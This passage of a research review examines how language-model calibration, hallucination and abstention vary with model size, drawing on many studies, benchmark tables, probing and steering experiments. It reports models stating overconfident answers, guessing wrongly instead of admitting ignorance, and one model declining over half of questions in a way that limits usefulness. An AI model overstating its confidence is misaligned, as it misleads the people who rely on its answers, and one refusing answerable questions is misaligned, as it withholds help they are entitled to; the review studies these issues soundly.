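The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues' token-based measure averages over the whole response, including a short explanation, so a fluent explanation can raise the measured confidence in a wrong answer. The GPT-4 test used only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Tao and colleagues also measured confidence using the numbers that models stated and hedging words such as "probably", which a separate model rated. A base model may do badly on these measures because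 it has not learned to follow the instructions.

In the same tests, larger Qwen3 models were generally better calibrated and had higher AUROCs, but the gains levelled off and the 8B model was already competitive. The 0.6B and 1.7B models were often close to guessing. For hedging words, however, AUROC partly fell as size increased. Small models often did not follow the requested format, and the rating model rated those responses as uncertain. Because many of them were also wrong, the small models' higher AUROC came from failing to follow instructions rather than from better self-assessment.

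### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each open question and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style.

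Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that answered directly were well calibrated at almost every size, even below a billion parameters. Across models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale. Kadavath and colleagues got different results with multiple-choice questions, possibly because that format also requires a model to link letters to options, which small models may do badly.

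Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result through the training objective. Suppose a base model gives 70% to one of two answers on a group of questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673, using natural logarithms. Training should therefore remove the error if the model can easily learn the correction. Before writing an answer, the model must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed, but the argument doesn't require it to be large.

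The explanation also predicts where calibration can fail. Preference training doesn't minimise this loss, and in one comparison of three related Mistral 7B models, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. Step-by-step reasoning can also break calibration, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation. Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident in mathematics. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong answers, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%.

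Calibration on long texts improves only slowly with model size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared a model's entropy while it writes with its prediction loss on human text, which are equal in a calibrated model. In base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, entropy rose as the text got longer, probably because an unusual token makes the following text less predictable.

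For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, calibration error was roughly proportional to model size raised to the power −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code. A model ten times as large would have about 26% less error on prose and 55% less on code. In the older Llama 2 and Pythia families, error on prose barely changed with size. Instruction tuning lowered entropy but increased loss on human text, and in the largest models entropy became too low.

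### Stated confidence barely changes with size

Shen gives the clearest explanation for falling calibration error. Shen asked 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: accuracy | 33.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% | 87.9% | 91.8% |
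| ARC-Challenge: ECE | 0.497 | 0.210 | 0.229 | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| ARC-Challenge: AUROC | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.554 | 0.579 | 0.655 |
| TruthfulQA: accuracy | 22.4% | 42.9% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 78.5% |
| TruthfulQA: ECE | 0.631 | 0.412 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.129 |
| TruthfulQA: AUROC | 0.477 | 0.495 | 0.537 | 0.581 | 0.629 |

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models are better calibrated here because their accuracy rises towards a confidence level that hardly changes. AUROC also rises with size in Qwen2.5, so its larger models are slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But AUROC does not rise steadily in every family. Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 89.2% and an ECE of only 0.068 on ARC-Challenge, yet its AUROC was 0.509.

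If rising accuracy explains most of the trend, the advantage of larger models should shrink or disappear when accuracy is equal. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested this with three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only MMLU-Pro questions on which all three agreed. Each model was therefore right on the same 780 questions and wrong on the same 656. The Brier score got worse with each increase in size. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that larger models are more confident whether they are right or wrong.

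The benefit of size is clearer in commercial models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. In each generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, for example, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. Better accuracy also lowers the Brier score, but it cannot fully explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's result. The model answered 82.7% of questions correctly, and stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong.

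The choice of questions makes this easier. A quarter of them ask for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and models tended to state 25% confidence for these. A model needs less self-knowledge to tell these questions from ordinary ones than to find its errors among questions of the same kind.

### Reasoning models

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, before and after reinforcement learning. Its training methods include GRPO, which rewards correct answers, and RLCR, which also rewards calibrated confidence. The results come from a single training run per model and method.

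| Training | Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accuracy | 26.8% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| None | ECE | 0.531 | 0.468 | 0.474 |
| None | AUROC | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| GRPO | Accuracy | 46.0% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| GRPO | ECE | 0.391 | 0.221 | 0.174 |
| GRPO | AUROC | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | Accuracy | 49.4% | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| RLCR | ECE | 0.145 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| RLCR | AUROC | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.837 |

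Calibration improves steadily with size only after GRPO, and rising accuracy again seems to be the main reason. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. For the GRPO models, the sums are 85%, 88% and 89%, so average confidence would have changed little while accuracy rose by 26 percentage points. With RLCR, the smallest model has the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC.

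Reasoning has different effects on different kinds of confidence. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3's reasoning mode improved calibration at every size they tested. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning hardly affected the confidence stated by a 32B model trained to forecast news events. When the model had to answer immediately, its confidence on each question was nearly the same as after reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

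### What calibration reveals about internal directions

If a model's confidence is better calibrated and also separates right answers from wrong ones, usable information about correctness is reaching the output, but this does not show that an internal direction has become cleaner. Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the stated confidence of an 8B forecasting model. The two predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Stated confidences above 50% were too high.

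They also compared two general-purpose models of different sizes, of which GLM-4.5-Air is the larger.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| ECE, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |

The larger model's stated confidence is slightly better calibrated, but its probe is less well calibrated. Both AUROCs are slightly higher in the larger model. The probe's higher ECE may reflect the type of probe, because Sarfati and colleagues used an attention-based probe for GLM-4.5-Air, and such probes were persistently overconfident in their 8B model. Because a probe's ECE depends partly on its design, AUROC is a better measure of how well the internal signal separates the two groups.

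*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found a larger gap between internal signals and stated confidence. Miao and Ungar trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, taken before the models answered. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the activations for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. If the distributions are normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. The same model's stated confidence had an ECE of 36% on competition mathematics.

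A second probe, trained to predict stated confidence, used a direction nearly perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Stated confidence may still be related to accuracy, because a trained probe can point away from the difference between group averages. When Miao and Ungar compared those differences directly, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. The relationship depends on the task as well as the model.

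Miao and Ungar then used the first probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question and steered its stated confidence towards that estimate. On competition mathematics, the ECE fell from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral 7B and from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Calibration can therefore improve a great deal without a change to the model's weights or the internal signal that the probe reads.

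Training can have a similar effect. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that calibration training helps by improving how the late layers map an existing signal to stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with a version trained for calibrated reasoning, and their results on mathematics partly fit this account. With training, the AUROC of token-based confidence rose from 0.752 to 0.865, and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.929. The larger gain for token-based confidence suggests that training mainly made existing information more available in the output, though the internal signal may also have improved.

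We do not yet know whether this gap between internal signals and stated confidence narrows in larger models. Miao and Ungar tested only models of about the same size, and the two GLM models differ in more than size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their probe produces a score rather than a probability, so its calibration error cannot be calculated.

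## Do larger models hallucinate less?

Larger models usually give fewer wrong answers to factual questions because they have learned more of the answers. They are not consistently better at declining to answer when they lack the facts. In the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 397 billion parameters guesses somewhat more often in this situation than one with 4 billion. Post-training can change how often a model declines by far more than this difference, and recent releases have included both increases and decreases.

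### Three ways to count wrong answers

Published hallucination rates often differ in what they divide by. This section uses three:

- The overall error rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions.
- The error rate when answering is their share among the questions the model attempted.
- The guessing rate is their share among the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

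Suppose a small and a large model each face the same 1,000 questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong | 480 | 300 |
| Declined | 320 | 100 |
| Overall error rate | 48% | 30% |
| Error rate when answering | 71% | 33% |
| Guessing rate | 60% | 75% |

The large model can correctly answer three times as many questions as the small model, and it gives fewer false answers across a broad mix of questions. But when it lacks the answer, it declines only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for the small model. It may well give more false answers than the small model to someone who asks only questions that neither can answer.

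The rates are linked by a simple formula:

$$\text{overall error rate} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{guessing rate}$$

For the large model, this is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. Even if it never declined to answer, it would be wrong on only 40% of the questions, so its knowledge is enough to keep its error rate below the small model's.

The guessing rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, because it treats every question the model did not answer correctly as one it could not answer. A model can therefore lower its rate by declining questions it could have got right, and a model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

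### Why base models hallucinate

Some hallucination follows from the way base models learn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any rule or pattern, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. The bound is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

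The argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training corpus contains one million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people who appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people missing from the corpus. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to new statements. Almost all of these will be false, because the corpus doesn't contain the new people's birthdays and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that only repeated its training text would avoid these errors, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would give all of the probability to statements that make up only about 80% of further text.

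For at least 99% of training sets, the simplest version of the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training documents $n$. The proof assumes that every document is true, contains at most one arbitrary fact and is an independent sample from a fixed source. It also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

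Even when these assumptions hold, the bound is sometimes too weak to guarantee anything. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing about birthdays unless over 82% of them appear only once. It is useful for facts with far more false alternatives. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound also guarantees nothing when the corpus is large relative to the set of unseen statements.

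Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". They turn a language model into a classifier, which accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They then test this classifier on an equal mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. The model's own error rate is at least about twice the classifier's, minus small corrections, so a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time implies a model that is wrong about 20% of the time or more. For arbitrary facts, this leads to

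$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ is the miscalibration. For birthdays, $E$ is 364. If $s$ is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 8% with one million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate not much above $s$, so the bound is nearly tight for large training sets.

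### What the bounds imply about size

Neither formula contains the number of parameters, so the same lower bound applies to a small and a large model if both are calibrated and trained on the same text. More text does not necessarily lower the bound, because in many natural distributions the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the sample grows. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, gave three different wrong dates when Kalai and colleagues asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew.

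Size matters for facts that appear more often. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate these, and they name limited capacity as a possible separate cause. Kalai and colleagues formalize this with another lower bound on the error rate, which depends on the best classifier a given type of model could provide. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of", and will be wrong half the time. If a larger type of model can reproduce every smaller one, this bound stays the same or falls as models grow.

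We therefore expect larger models to make fewer errors on facts that appear repeatedly in training, but to keep making errors on facts that appear once or never. The models that Hron and colleagues trained on a knowledge graph fit this pattern.

The bounds also don't make hallucination inevitable for an assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it only looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a system is miscalibrated as a model of text, and both formulas imply that avoiding errors requires miscalibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this trade-off by deliberately miscalibrating models to favour well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

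OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, makes a related argument that small models could even have an advantage. When asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is. The example is plausible for whole subjects that a model knows nothing about. It applies less clearly to subjects where a small model also knows some facts and not others, and the post gives no measurements by model size. A small model may also guess even when its limits are easy to recognise.

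### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a blind guess on a question with four options is worth 0.25 points on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

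OpenAI illustrates the effect with two models on SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. The last two columns follow from its figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

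Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score of answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and with 90% it costs nine.

Kalai and colleagues show that common grading favours guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models it causes, because they did not train the same model under two grading rules. Developers also train models for many things besides benchmark scores, and models that face the same public benchmarks differ greatly in how often they decline to answer.

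### Open-weight models by size

A few benchmarks score abstention separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is the most widely used source of current figures. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including one about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer without web search and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

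Jackson and colleagues call the guessing rate the "hallucination rate", and they count partly right answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Their main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score implies that a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, but the prompt does not include this threshold, so some differences in guessing may come from models applying different thresholds.

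Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy clearly rises with size, but the guessing rate does not consistently fall. According to Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its guessing rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored models of similar or greater size.

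Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the 397B Qwen3.5 model in February and the 4B and 9B models in March. The table combines the results. The 9B model's accuracy and the first two error rates are calculated from the published numbers, ignoring partly right answers.

| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 9B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.8% | about 14% | 30% |
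| Overall error rate | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| Error rate when answering | 84% | 83% | 67% |
| Guessing rate | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Omniscience Index | −57 | −56 | −32 |

This is the same pattern as in the invented example. The largest model answers more than twice as many questions correctly as the smallest and gives fewer wrong answers, but it declines less often when it doesn't have the correct answer. With 6,000 questions, the difference of 8 percentage points in the guessing rate is unlikely to be due to chance. The 27B model's index of −42 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also lies between those of the smaller and larger models.

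However, the 397B model can answer many of the questions that the 4B model misses, so the two guessing rates are measured on different sets of questions. The questions the larger model misses are probably harder, which should make it decline more often. But it may also recognise more of the people and subjects in them, which could make it guess more often, since recognising a name suppressed the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Comparing the models only on questions that neither can answer would show whether the larger one is more inclined to guess.

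The effect of size is also small compared with differences between developers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe entities from a knowledge graph and reports how many descriptions are correct, hallucinated or withheld. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are nearly the same size, and each described 38.80% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and declined about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% and declined under 3%. Their guessing rates were therefore 49% and 96%, a gap about six times as large as the one between Qwen3.5 4B and 397B.

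In the same benchmark, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer 55.93% of the questions. Declining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, according to *KGHaluBench*.

### The 2024 finding that larger models avoid questions less

In 2024, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, a paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, popularized the idea that scaling makes models less likely to decline to answer. Early models often avoided questions, while models that were larger and better trained to follow instructions were more likely to give wrong answers that looked sensible, including on difficult questions where human checkers often missed the error.

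The finding is about size and instruction training together, so it doesn't show that extra parameters alone make a model answer more. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problem in newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They describe these examples as anecdotal and don't give rates for them to compare across sizes.

Results on SimpleQA from the same year already suggested that training could instead make models decline to answer more often. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that GPT-4o mini and o1-mini answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-4o and o1-preview. But o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, declined more often than the two GPT-4o models. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

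### Leading models in late 2026

Since then, abstention has shown no steady trend. In three recent pairs of successive releases, the newer model was more accurate each time, but its guessing rate was higher in two pairs and lower in one.

| Older and newer model | Change in accuracy | Guessing rate, older | Guessing rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | +7 points | 36% | 50% |
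| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | +1.8 points | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | +4 points | 92% | 51% |

The Opus figures are from Artificial Analysis (July 2026) and the Fable figures from Artificial Analysis (September 2026). Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, a record at the time, but its overall error rate was about 24%, compared with 22% for Fable 5. Its extra wrong answers offset its extra correct ones, so the two models were level on the index. GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Its guessing rate fell, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found for earlier models.

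Google's models changed even more. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. As of early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but this change is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

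Claude Fable 5.2 leads the same ranking with 79% accuracy and an index of 67. The difference between the two figures implies that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, and this share is its guessing rate. Even the most knowledgeable model therefore guesses wrongly more often than it declines or gives a partial answer.

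Some very small models also have among the lowest guessing rates. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% in the December ranking. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model with such a low rate must decline nearly every question that it doesn't answer at least partly correctly. Whatever its accuracy, its index cannot be below −1, so it outscores Qwen3.5 397B, which scored −32. Its answers are safer to rely on, but it may give very few. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while answering little. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

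### Why size cannot explain the closed models' results

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose the number of parameters, so most of these models are hard to place on a graph of hallucination against size. Grok 4 is an exception, as Elon Musk has said it has 3 trillion parameters.

Outsiders sometimes estimate a closed model's size from its performance. When Claude Fable 5 scored well for accuracy in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) suggested that it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, because accuracy rises with size in open-weight models. This is a reasonable guess about one model, but it is not evidence that size improves accuracy in closed models, because it is based on that assumption.

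Product tiers are only a rough guide to model size. Claude 4.5 Haiku is in Anthropic's small tier and Claude 4.1 Opus is in its large one. On the original benchmark, Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a guessing rate of 26%, while Opus had 36% and 48%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, and Opus to about 31%. Haiku, presumably the smaller model, gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer much more often. The two models also belong to different generations, so their training probably differs as well as their size.

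Comparing successive releases has the same problem, because a developer may change the pretraining data, the post-training and the amount of reasoning at once. The guessing rate is particularly sensitive to post-training. GPT-6 Astra's fall from 92% to 51% could come from any of these changes or from a change in size.

A score sometimes includes answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safety system redirects some Fable 5 requests to another model, and in Artificial Analysis' June test, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in place of Fable 5.

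## Do larger models act on what they internally register?

Models often fail to act on signals that a probe can read easily, and researchers have found this in small models and in models with up to at least 11 billion parameters. The Bielik models, for example, almost never declined to describe an athlete, even one who does not exist. It is less clear whether the link between signal and behaviour changes with size, because models that differ in size usually differ in post-training too. So far, the evidence suggests that post-training matters more than size. Models of nearly the same size can behave in opposite ways, and one training method brought models of three sizes to about the same level of self-knowledge.

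### Three exceptions in 2,520 answers

Brzezinka sampled five answers from each Bielik model about each of the 126 famous, obscure and invented athletes. A language model sorted the 2,520 answers into direct assertions, refusals and hedges, and people checked some at random. Direct assertions made up 99.88% of the answers, and the rest were two refusals and one hedge. Yet a probe separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly at every model size.

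The 11B model declined in only 2 of its 420 answers about obscure and invented athletes, and the smaller models never declined. Brzezinka takes this as a sign that the capacity to refuse emerges with scale. Two refusals are too few to show that, because both would come from the largest model one time in sixteen even if every answer were equally likely to be a refusal.

The prompt told the models to answer in one sentence, which probably discouraged refusals, though one of the two Gemma-4 models still refused often under the same prompt. The table counts the athletes for whom a model refused in all five attempts.

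| | Gemma-4 E4B | Gemma-4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Obscure | 0 of 42 | 28 of 42 |
| Invented | 0 of 42 | 24 of 42 |

Brzezinka attributes Bielik 11B's lack of refusals to its tuning, despite the apparent effect of size in this table. Bielik is almost as large as Gemma-4 12B, and its activations separate famous from invented names better. The zeros for E4B are also somewhat uncertain, because Brzezinka searched for set phrases to find refusals in the Gemma-4 models. An earlier search of this kind on Bielik missed both real refusals and wrongly flagged a song title.

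Gemma-4 12B's refusals follow familiarity more closely than knowledge. It consistently declined to answer about 7 of the 35 famous athletes it could not describe reliably (20%), compared with 62% of the obscure and invented ones. This is what one would expect if recognising a name suppresses a default refusal, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit.

### Invented history in models without post-training

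Brzezinka's models were all assistants. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that has only learned to continue text ever expresses uncertainty. They trained a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese and compared it with four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese rinna models. None of the eight had post-training.

Chen and colleagues did not probe activations. Their internal measure was perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For a text of $T$ tokens to which the model gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

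$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

The Chinese test had 92 prompts about real events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/30 has a perplexity of 30. Average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures.

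To measure stated uncertainty, Chen and colleagues sampled at least 30 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "unknown". For the English and Japanese models, they used a separate set of questions for this, so perplexity and stated uncertainty were measured on different prompts. The table gives the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones, followed by the share of continuations that contained an uncertainty phrase.

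| | Perplexity ratio | Phrases, familiar questions | Phrases, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 355M | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 774M | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 1.56B | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna 110M | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna 336M | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1.3B | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Classical Chinese 318M | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |

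Invented history was less predictable than real history in six of the eight models, and the ratio between the two rose with model size in both families. The use of uncertainty phrases showed no such trend. The largest GPT-2 model used more of them on unfamiliar questions, but the difference could be due to chance.

The Chinese model used these phrases more often on familiar questions. In the classical texts, a courtier may say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model reproduces this pattern. Counting such phrases is therefore a crude way to measure doubt.

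Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. In the two smallest Japanese models, the invented events were more predictable than the real ones, presumably because of the prompts' wording. "The art of flying" is also an unlikely phrase no matter who presents it. A rising ratio may reflect both better knowledge of history and a better sense of which words go together.

Chen and colleagues conclude that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training. Their results fit this view, but they did not test post-trained versions of these models or any model above 1.6 billion parameters.

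### Confidence and the threshold for answering

The gap between what a model registers internally and what it acts on also appears in other tasks. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's own replies caught 45.1% of the hazards. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC is not a detection rate. If the probe's scores for hazardous and harmless cases are normally distributed with equal spread, it could catch about 95% of hazards at a 10% false-alarm rate.

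*TRAPSBench* (2026) tested whether a probe succeeds mainly on questions that the model already declines, using models that answer questions about images and video. When the probe was limited to unanswerable questions for which a model had confidently made up an answer, along with matched answerable ones, it did almost as well as on the full set.

A model that never abstains may be ignoring the signal, or it may be using it with a very low threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* offers a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers gave models questions with four options and recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen one. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In simplified form, their model of the decision is

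$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\theta - c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence from the first round, $\theta$ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and the slope $b$ measures how strongly abstention depends on confidence. If $b$ is zero, confidence has no effect on abstention.

For GPT-4o, $\theta$ was about 77%, and a 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Its decisions to abstain therefore depend on its confidence, but only loosely. When GPT-4o had to answer every question, it was right on 63.7%. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of those. On similar questions, its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. Assuming normal distributions again, if it had answered only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence, it would have been right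 on about 94% of those.

The researchers changed the signal directly in Gemma 3 27B by steering the model along the difference between its states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. As steering moved from the strongest push towards low confidence to the strongest push towards high confidence, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Right answers rose from 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers rose from 14% to 43%.

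This is strong evidence that a direction in a fairly large model can control abstention, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence about facts. The researchers sorted the questions by how far the model preferred its best answer to the abstention option, so the direction may partly encode a preference for the abstention option.

The same study shows that an abstention rate reveals little by itself. With the same prompt, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 4%. In another test, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level. Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until that level reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt without changing the model's weights. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%.

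### A null result at 27 billion parameters

Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 decline to answer by steering with a single latent. Vicentino tried to repeat this in Qwen3.6-27B, a model tuned for reasoning. The best latent reached an AUROC of 0.814, within the margin of error of a logistic regression probe's 0.887. But steering with that latent did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge better.

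Vicentino then removed 200 latents at once, 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of removing random sets of 200, but an audit of the answers suggested that it did not reflect control over refusals.

| Answers about known entities | Before | After removing 200 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Right | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

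Removing these latents eliminated the model's right answers, so it apparently damaged recall as well. Vicentino calls the result induced confabulation. If the latents only kept the model from answering, removing them should have turned some refusals into answers and left the right answers intact. The model was right on only 8% of these questions before the removal, so this is a poor test of how well its refusals track its knowledge.

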